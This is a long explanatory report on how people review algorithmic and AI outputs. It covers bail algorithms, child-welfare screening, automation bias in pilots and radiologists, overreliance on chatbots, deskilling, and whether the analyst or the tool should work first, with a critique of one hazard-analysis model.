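Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override the recommendations, and did so 18 per cent of the time. They overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

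Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the overrides are hard to score. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Their cases show roughly how all defendants with such scores would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release and had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. The shares had to match because a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at spotting risk.

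Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15 per cent. The number of releases was the same, so the people whom judges released against the algorithm's ranking were riskier than those they detained instead. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so comparing override rates would not have identified them. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm did not consider. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk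 defendants after hearing about a different defendant's arrest for a violent crime.

Overrides could not reliably be limited to the good judges, because the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify them, even with an average of about 600 cases each. An agency with fewer cases, or without measurable outcomes, would have even less chance of identifying its best reviewers.

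Whether algorithms make better decisions than judges depends on the algorithm and the court. Ben-Michael (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reports a randomised trial of a pretrial risk score. Seeing the score's recommendations did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or a large language model would have made them less accurate. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

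### Screeners who resisted a faulty tool

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more success. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier contact with welfare services and the courts. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be taken into care, it marked the investigation as "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

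The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros, so workers had seen wrong scores in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all the cases marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that the tool had marked by mistake.

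The workers were even better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. The investigators who then visited the families opened a case or provided services for more than half of the cases that should have scored higher, but only 15 per cent of the others. This is good evidence that the workers were noticing real signs of risk, because it does not depend on the tool's own scoring.

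The workers still followed many of the mistaken flags. Following them may not have been wrong, since most faulty scores were close to the correct ones and some of the families may have needed a visit anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not run an experiment, so they cannot say exactly what protected the workers from the tool's errors. They suggest that the workers benefited from still seeing the correct records and from having learned the job before the tool arrived. Workers trained with the tool from their first day might not do as well.

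### Why the two studies point in different directions

The bail study compares judges with a tool that was working normally, while the Allegheny study looks at cases where the tool had broken down. The arithmetic above implies that overrides are much more likely to improve the result when the tool is often wrong. Reviewers could therefore be valuable during a fault and harmful the rest of the time. Their overall value would then depend on how often faults occur and how much damage those faults do, which neither study measured.

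The workers also had better information. They had heard the caller's account, which the tool had not used, and they could look up the records it had misread. The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a report that contained the algorithm's inputs and a few other facts, such as the defendant's address and a fuller description of the charges. The hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. Most judges had little to add, and what they added was often noise.

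The studies also used different measures. Angelova and colleagues compared judges' decisions with what defendants did. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly tested whether workers' decisions were closer to the corrected score than to the faulty one. Workers could meet that standard and still do worse than a correctly working tool, so the study does not show that they would outperform one.

A later trial in Colorado, covering 4,681 children, gives some support to the explanation about information. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly chose which families' risk scores child-protection teams could see. The scores were based on past records and left out the current allegation, which the teams had just heard read aloud. That allegation can be a broken leg in Meehl's sense, because a child with no history but a clear report of sexual abuse will get a low score even though the law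 requires an investigation.

Children whose scores were visible to the teams went on to have 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm also fell, though the drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams did not simply investigate more of the high-scoring children. Their notes mentioned family structure and recent changes more often, which suggests that the score saved them from piecing together the family's history and left more time to consider information the tool lacked.

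Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the tool together would outperform the tool alone, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for augmentation. The trial had no group in which the tool made the decisions, partly because the law did not allow it, so they had to estimate how it would have performed. Their assumptions favoured the tool. Under the more realistic ones, the teams still did better, but by a margin that chance could explain.

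The success of overrides also depended on outside knowledge in a commercial setting. AICPA & CIMA's *AI or human decisions* (2024), a summary of research that the accounting body commissioned, describes an American car-parts retailer where analysts could override a model's stock recommendations. Their overrides worked best when they had local information from shop owners. Sales managers and other generalists did better than the specialist stock planners, which suggests that the most specialised person is not always the best reviewer.

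### From yes-or-no answers to written analysis

Bail and child-welfare decisions are simpler than the reports that many analysts write. Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied this more complex kind of work in a well-known early experiment, first released in 2023, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some of the consultants used GPT-4, then the leading language model. On product-development tasks, those with GPT-4 worked about 25 per cent faster than colleagues without it, and graders rated their work higher. On a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

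The second result is worse than a lack of synergy, because people with the tool did worse than people without it. The experiment is out of date as a guide to what AI can do, since current models are far more capable than GPT-4. It still shows that skilled professionals can fail to notice when their tool is bad at a task that looks much like the others.

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI companion for a university's security operations centre, where analysts check alerts about possible attacks on the network. The tool searched the logs, drafted a report with a verdict and recommended what to do. During their normal work, analysts chose when to use it and remained responsible for the result. The study covers 108 alerts from April to July 2026. Six analysts took part, but three handled 100 of the alerts.

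The analysts reused at least some of the tool's text on 91 per cent of tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67 per cent. They seem to have trusted its research more than its verdicts. Fifteen of the changed verdicts concerned one kind of alert, which the tool had marked as uncertain because the traffic looked unusual. The analysts knew that students on the network often ran software that produced such traffic, and closed the tickets as harmless. In another case, the tool invented a suspicious web address, and an analyst exposed the error by asking where the address had come from.

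Adoption rose sharply after the researchers made the tool attach screenshots of its sources, because analysts could then check a claim without repeating the search. The three main users believed the tool saved them time, and Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30 to 50 per cent. They got that figure by comparing recorded times with the analysts' own estimates of how long they used to take. One analyst's typical ticket took 20.6 minutes with the tool. The same analyst had estimated that, without it, a routine ticket took 8 minutes and a complex one took 20 to 30.

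The study did not measure whether the final verdicts were correct. It had no comparison group, and the analysts may have picked tickets they expected the tool to handle well. The analysts had also read the tool's draft before giving their own verdict, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation. The results show that analysts found the tool useful, but they cannot show augmentation or synergy in accuracy.

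The direction of the changes makes this gap more serious. The analysts changed 36 verdicts, making 34 less alarming and only two more alarming. They accepted all 38 of the tool's "benign" verdicts. A tool that overrated threats, reviewed by analysts who knew their network well, would produce this pattern, but so would analysts who had grown too relaxed about alerts. If any of the tickets they closed as harmless was a real attack, the study's figures would not show it. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets, which would give at least a rough idea of how many of the 34 changes were right.

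## Why do reviewers accept wrong machine analysis?

The security analysts who accepted all 38 of their tool's "benign" verdicts may have been right every time. If they were wrong, the likely cause is automation bias, which psychologists have studied since the 1990s. This bias leads reviewers to make errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice even though better evidence is available, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it.

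Both errors could happen with the chemical-plant matrix. A tool might mark the overhaul announcement as strong evidence against a hidden site, and the analyst might accept the mark. Or the tool might leave out the night-time lorries, and the analyst might never think of them. The omission is harder to catch because the matrix contains no mark to question.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. For half of the students, an automated aid announced these events and told them which button to press. The aid failed on 12 of the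 100 events, staying silent on six and giving a wrong instruction on six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

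The aid still raised the total score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, its users got 83 right and people without it got 72. The averages imply that on the 12 events where it failed, its users got fewer than six right, while people without it got almost all of them. An organisation that looked only at the total would see the real improvement but miss how badly the aid's users handled the cases in which they were the only safeguard.

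The students underrated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81 per cent of events when it caught 94 per cent, so blind faith does not explain the result. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

### Where the attention goes

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman, a co-author of the four-stage model of automation, and Dietrich Manzey attributed both errors to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks neglect whichever seems safest to neglect, and checking a reliable tool's work seems very safe to skip. Each time a reviewer skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one feels more reasonable. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as beginners and concluded that practice alone does not remove it.

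Some neglect of checking is sensible, because checking an accurate tool turns up few errors. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes. If the tool is wrong in one case in 20, a reviewer who checks everything will find an error every 100 minutes on average. If it is wrong in one case in 500, that rises to about 42 hours. Few people can stay alert for that long with so little to find, so reviewers tend to check more accurate tools less well. Experiments support this, showing that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

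Reviewers can also fail to pay attention to evidence in a file they have opened. Parasuraman and Manzey describe people who looked at the contradictory evidence and followed the tool anyway, apparently without taking in what they saw. A log of the documents a reviewer opened is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer considered them.

### Radiologists with wrong advice

Wrong advice misleads radiologists as well as students in a laboratory, even though radiologists have expertise and more at stake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

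| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly. The radiologists saw a suggestion every time, so the experiment does not show how they would have rated those 12 images without one. The 12 images may also have been harder, which could explain some of the gap.

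In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judge 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, judge the same images with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The readers' median detection rate on those cancers fell from 71 per cent alone to 39 per cent with the tool. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these images, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

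The tool's false alarms did not have the same effect. On 14 healthy mammograms that it had wrongly flagged, the readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with the tool and 21 per cent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, in which the tool gave three areas suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the tool and two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. The tool's omissions were therefore a greater danger in this study than its false alarms, although most discussion of review focuses on whether people will reject bad advice.

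These figures are too uncertain to predict how many cancers a hospital would miss. The study had only ten readers, they always used the tool second, and two-thirds of the images showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. The size of the effect also varies between studies. In Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

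The same effect on attention helps reviewers when the tool is right. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports a Dutch study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. With AI support, they spent more time on areas that contained real lesions and were more accurate overall.

### Cognitive surrender

The radiologists at least had to look at an image, but people who consult a chatbot can skip the problem entirely. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone deliberately hands a limited task to a tool such as a calculator and stays in charge of the reasoning.

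Shaw and Nave ran three experiments, with 1,372 participants, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. Participants could ask a chatbot for help. Shaw and Nave had secretly set it to answer some questions correctly and to confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others.

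In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0 per cent right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8 per cent of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who got more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

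The figure of 79.8 per cent probably overstates how much reasoning people gave up. Many people reach the chatbot's wrong answer unaided, and the group without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some participants counted as following it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall of about 14 points in accuracy is better evidence of harm. But participants could have checked each answer with a little arithmetic, which is far easier than checking an assessment of a foreign weapons programme.

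### What fluent text adds

A cockpit alarm only gives an instruction, but a language model can produce what looks like a colleague's finished work. A human draft often shows where its author was unsure, through a blank cell or a note to ask someone, while a model fills every cell in the same style. This finished format encourages omission errors in particular, because a reviewer who sees 40 complete rows in a failure analysis has no hint that a forty-first is missing.

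Well-argued text can also make people much more confident without making them more accurate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had 123 students answer science and logic questions and then discuss some of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model that has since been withdrawn. On the final question, the model always argued against the student's first answer. After conversations that typically lasted about a minute, the students' average confidence rose from 21 to 76 per cent, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent. The model persuaded them 82 per cent of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76 per cent when it argued for a true one, a difference that chance could explain.

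Those numbers are high partly because the researchers told the model to persuade and chose a final question that each student was unsure about. A normal analytic tool isn't told to persuade. But a later experiment in the same series found that far more people changed their minds after a conversation with the model than after seeing only its answer, so the model's prose had an effect beyond the answer it gave.

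Citations can have a similar effect. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations had been picked at random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Many readers seem to take a citation, which only makes it possible to check a claim, as a sign that somebody has checked it.

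AI advice also makes people less willing to say that they do not know, even when the advice is wrong and they have a reason to be accurate, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). The risk-of-bias method depends on assessors choosing "no information" when a trial report lacks the relevant details. A reviewer who has just read a confidently worded paragraph from an AI tool may find it harder to choose that option.

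### When people reject good advice

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a tool that is more accurate than they are, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They had also seen the model make mistakes, which they forgave less easily than a person's.

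Rejecting correct machine analysis can be as harmful as automation bias. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

How much people know about AI affects whether they trust it too little or too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a military scenario. Participants gave an answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests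 that a short introductory course could do harm by teaching staff enough to trust a tool but not enough to see its limits.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust matched the quality of the advice more closely than the public's did. This may be because their training covers AI and military technology, but the academy also selects its students, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the cause. Neither experiment tested people under the pressures of a real operation.

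Whether people can see the tool's errors probably matters even more. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the right answer after each conversation followed consistently accurate models 67 per cent of the time and consistently wrong ones 21 per cent. People without that feedback followed the accurate models 38 per cent of the time and the wrong ones 48 per cent, and past accuracy made no reliable difference. Trust mostly started high and fell only when people saw evidence of error.

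Aversion is therefore most likely where errors are visible and reviewers are sure of their own skill, as with the bail judges who overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. Automation bias is more likely where errors stay hidden, workloads are heavy and the tool has a good record. Most structured analysis is done under these conditions, although one embarrassing public failure could lead the same office to reject a good tool.

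### Losing the skill to check

Even an attentive reviewer needs to know enough to recognise a mistake, and using the tool may erode that knowledge. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes this problem among people who supervise industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operators. The operators must also watch a process that rarely fails, which people do badly, and take over when it does. Taking over demands more skill than the routine work did, but the operators get less practice because they no longer do that work.

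Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they learned the job by hand, while later operators will not have that experience. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on human training. She also argued that if an organisation uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a task, it cannot expect a human reviewer to tell whether the computer's decisions are right. A reviewer in that position can judge only whether an answer looks acceptable, and fluently written answers usually look acceptable.

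The best-known evidence that expert skill fades is a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). The four centres studied introduced an AI tool for spotting bowel polyps in late 2021, and doctors then used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

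The result is worrying but does not establish that the doctors lost skill. The study had no comparison centres without AI, and it examined different patients before and after the tool was introduced. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even the examinations with AI found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, below the earlier rate without it, which suggests that something besides the tool had changed. Three months is a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the tool to highlight polyps, and looked less actively when it was off. That would harm patients just as much, but it might be easier to reverse. Repeating the study with comparison centres and a longer follow-up would help separate these explanations.

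Junior staff may never acquire the skill needed to review machine analysis. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs.

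Some people in the AI group learned well, mainly those who asked the assistant to explain things and did not simply take its code. But they chose that approach themselves, so it may not be why they learned well. The experiment covered about an hour of learning and cannot show what happens over years of work. Its results do fit the accounts of Hepenstal's intelligence analysts, who had learned from routine reading.

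### How well the usual remedies work

Organisations often respond to automation bias by warning people about it. Skitka's students already knew that the aid could fail, and the participants in Jones's experiments were told to think critically because the advisor might be wrong. Both groups still made many errors. These experiments did not compare people with and without the general warning, so it may have helped a little.

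Skitka tested more specific measures in a second experiment, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding the word "verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member. Telling students that they must verify instructions had no clear effect either. Explaining automation bias and its two errors helped students reject wrong instructions. Those with this training obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. But it did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid gave no prompt and they had to keep searching on their own.

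Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, found that people who had received wrong diagnoses from an aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only been told about such failures. Their checks were still incomplete.

Explanations don't always help reviewers catch a machine's errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the answer much easier to check. For example, a person can see at once whether a route highlighted on a maze runs through a wall. The screenshots in the university security tool probably helped analysts for the same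 reason. A paragraph explaining why a government's announcement is sincere, however, only gives the analyst another claim to assess.

Telling people how uncertain a tool's output is can also help. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, found that people agreed with a language model less often, and answered medical questions more accurately, when its answers expressed uncertainty in the first person. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch also suggests showing the probability of each output. But a tool can show a probability only for something it has marked. The tool in the NHS study displayed suspicion scores, and its users still missed cancers it had not marked. Lowering the threshold for prompts could mark more cancers, but it might also slow readers, who took 34 seconds on images with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on images with none.

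Payment and feedback together had a larger effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Half of its 450 participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. All participants also had one puzzle without the chatbot, which gives a baseline:

| Puzzles answered correctly | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
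| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People who received payment and feedback rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the others, and accepted its right answers slightly more often. They still did 19 points worse with a faulty chatbot than with none. The experiment always combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show which helped. An intelligence agency could pay for accuracy only where it later learned the answer, but it could provide some feedback by mixing old cases with known answers into a reviewer's work. Other remedies change the order of work, for example by making the reviewer answer before seeing the tool's output.

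Making people answer for their results has reduced errors among students, but not clearly among professionals. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found fewer errors among students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried a similar approach with airline pilots in a simulator, and it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt personally accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may only be because careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

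The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues that had never appeared but would have confirmed the automation's message. A reviewer who has to justify accepting a tool's wrong analysis may therefore sincerely describe evidence that did not exist.

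## Does it matter whether the analyst or the tool goes first?

The main argument for making analysts go first is that they cannot copy an answer they have not seen. This is a good argument, but experiments also show that people who have committed to an answer often reject the tool's correct advice. Going first helps most when analysts have plenty of time and the tool is not much better than they are. When time is short or the tool is much better, starting from the tool's work can give better results.

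The most explicit theory of how the order of work matters comes from safety engineering. In *The Competence Shadow* (March 2026), Siddique argues that a tool's draft narrows what an engineer thinks to look for. For example, if the system is a robot that cares for elderly people at home, a tool trained on general robotics literature might list collisions and mechanical failures but leave out what happens when someone with dementia misunderstands the robot. An engineer who starts from that list may never think of it either.

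### Four arrangements of work

Siddique compares four ways to divide a hazard analysis:

- **Tool first:** the tool drafts the analysis and an engineer reviews it.
- **Independent analyses:** the engineers and the tool work without seeing each other's lists, and a lead analyst merges the results.
- **Clerical tool:** engineers do all the reasoning, while the tool formats documents, fills in templates and cross-checks standards.
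- **Human first:** an engineer completes an analysis, then asks the tool what is missing.

Tool first is the usual choice, because it seems to save the most work. According to Siddique, it is also the only arrangement in which all four of the following mechanisms narrow the engineer's thinking:

| Mechanism | What happens | Share of ability left |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Engineers look for the kinds of hazard already in the draft | 0.8 |
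| Attention | They spend 70% of their effort checking listed hazards | 0.3 |
| Confidence | They doubt hazards that the tool did not list, and drop 30% of them | 0.7 |
| Time | Managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the schedule, say from 40 hours to 24 | 0.6 |

Multiplying the four shares gives 0.10, so a reviewer keeps only a tenth of their normal ability to find what the tool missed. Suppose a product has 100 hazards. An engineer working alone would find 85 of them, and the tool finds 65. An unaffected reviewer would find about 30 of the 35 that the tool missed, for a total of 95. The affected reviewer finds three, for a total of 68, which is 17 fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

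### The formulas

In the formulas below, *h* is the share of hazards an engineer finds alone (0.85), *t* is the share the tool finds (0.65), and *n* is the 0.10 from the table above.

| Arrangement | Share of hazards found | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool first | *t* + (1 − *t*) × *n* × *h* | 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 68% |
| Independent analyses | 1 − *cs* − (1 − *c*)(1 − *h*)³(1 − *t*) | 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 = 88% |
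| Clerical tool | *h* × (1 − *ed*) | 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) = 84% |
| Human first | *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × (1 − *v*) × *t* | 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 90% |

The formula for independent analyses covers three engineers and the tool. It allows for shared blind spots, or errors that all four are likely to make. The value *c* (0.3) is how strongly their errors are linked, and *s* (0.4) is the chance that all four miss a hazard where the link applies.

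The danger with a clerical tool is that it ends up doing real analysis. Siddique puts the chance of this at 3 per cent (*e*) and assumes that it would affect half of the hazards (*d*). In the human-first formula, *a* is the chance that the engineer accepts a hazard the tool suggests, and *v* is how much the engineer's list restricts the tool's own search.

### Checking the model

Siddique calls the parameters illustrative and says nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The percentages therefore follow from assumptions, and several of them fail when checked.

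The paper says that tool-first work matches an engineer working alone once the tool finds 74 per cent of hazards, but its own formula gives 84 per cent. With a 74 per cent tool, the tool and reviewer together would find only 76 per cent, well short of the 85 per cent the engineer finds alone. The correct threshold is almost as high as the engineer's own score because the reviewer adds so little to what the tool finds. The error makes tool-first work look safer than it is under the model.

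The comparison between 68 and 88 per cent is also unfair, because it sets one reviewer against three independent engineers. Three reviewers would raise the tool-first total to about 73 per cent. One engineer working independently of the tool would lower the merged total to about 84 per cent. That is impossible if the engineer alone finds 85 per cent, because merging two lists cannot remove hazards from either. The assumed blind spots are too large to be consistent with the other numbers.

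The human-first formula omits time pressure, although Siddique says it affects the engineer's initial work. If managers cut the time as sharply as in the tool-first case, the engineer's share falls from 85 to 51 per cent and the human-first total falls to about 67 per cent, which eliminates the whole advantage over tool-first work. An organisation that requires engineers to go first but gives them no extra time may therefore gain nothing.

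The model counts only hazards found, so the 70 per cent of their effort that reviewers spend checking the draft adds nothing to their score, even if they remove dozens of invalid hazards. A team could also score 100 per cent by listing every hazard it could imagine, valid or not.

The assumed narrowing also looks too severe. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, students with an aid noticed about 61 per cent as many unflagged events as those without one. When NHS mammogram readers used a tool, they detected about 55 per cent as many of the cancers it had missed as they did without it. Replacing Siddique's 10 per cent with these figures gives a tool-first total of 81 to 83 per cent, slightly worse than an engineer alone. But the students and readers only had to notice something in front of them, and a draft might do more harm when an engineer has to imagine a failure. Researchers could test this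 by giving engineers drafts with known omissions. If the tool finds 65 per cent of failures, its draft helps overall as long as reviewers still find at least two-thirds of the omitted failures they would have found without it.

### What changes when the tool is better

If the tool finds 95 per cent of hazards instead of 65, tool-first work finds slightly over 95 per cent and human-first work about 92. The human-first total is lower because the engineer still rejects 30 per cent of the tool's suggestions, most of which would now be worth accepting. Tool-first work finds more than human-first work once the tool finds about 91 per cent of hazards.

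Work order makes a large difference with a mediocre tool and a small one with an excellent tool, and the better order changes as the tool improves. With the 65 per cent tool, switching from tool first to human first adds 22 percentage points. Keeping the tool first and improving it to 95 per cent adds 27. The formulas therefore do not support Siddique's claim that a tool improves or degrades an analysis "depending entirely on how it is used, not how capable it is".

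With the excellent tool, the reviewer finds only about four extra hazards in every thousand. Nearly all of the analysis would come from the tool, even if an organisation called this decision support.

Still, organisations seldom know what share of hazards their tool finds, and human first is the safer choice under that uncertainty, provided the engineer gets enough time. In the model, an organisation that chooses human first and turns out to have a tool that finds 95 per cent of hazards will find about three percentage points fewer hazards than it would have with tool first. One that chooses tool first and turns out to have a tool that finds 50 per cent will find 54 per cent of the hazards, when human first would have found 89 per cent.

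### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing means making people reason at the moment of decision, for example by having them answer before they see advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or have to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

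Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether the order matters with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others were split into groups that had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

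| Correct ingredient identified | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on those questions. Overall, forcing made almost no difference. Judging by the averages, people in the forcing groups did slightly worse when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. Answering first was not significantly better than waiting or clicking, so the benefit may have come from the interruption rather than committing to an answer.

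The forcing designs most helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. Participants found these designs more complex, and those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An organisation that judged its review process by staff satisfaction might therefore remove the part that protects it from errors.

Recording the analyst's answer first can also preserve doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people chose "I don't know" 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. Analysts who had to mark what they did not know before opening the tool would at least leave a record of their doubt.

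*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that software hide the tool's output until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence and a confidence level. The proposal leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the tool or make accountants more committed to a wrong first answer.

### Trials of the two orders

Doctors seem to hold on to their first answers. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image, and eight gave a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. After seeing the results, those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or 5 per cent of the ones that disagreed with the AI.

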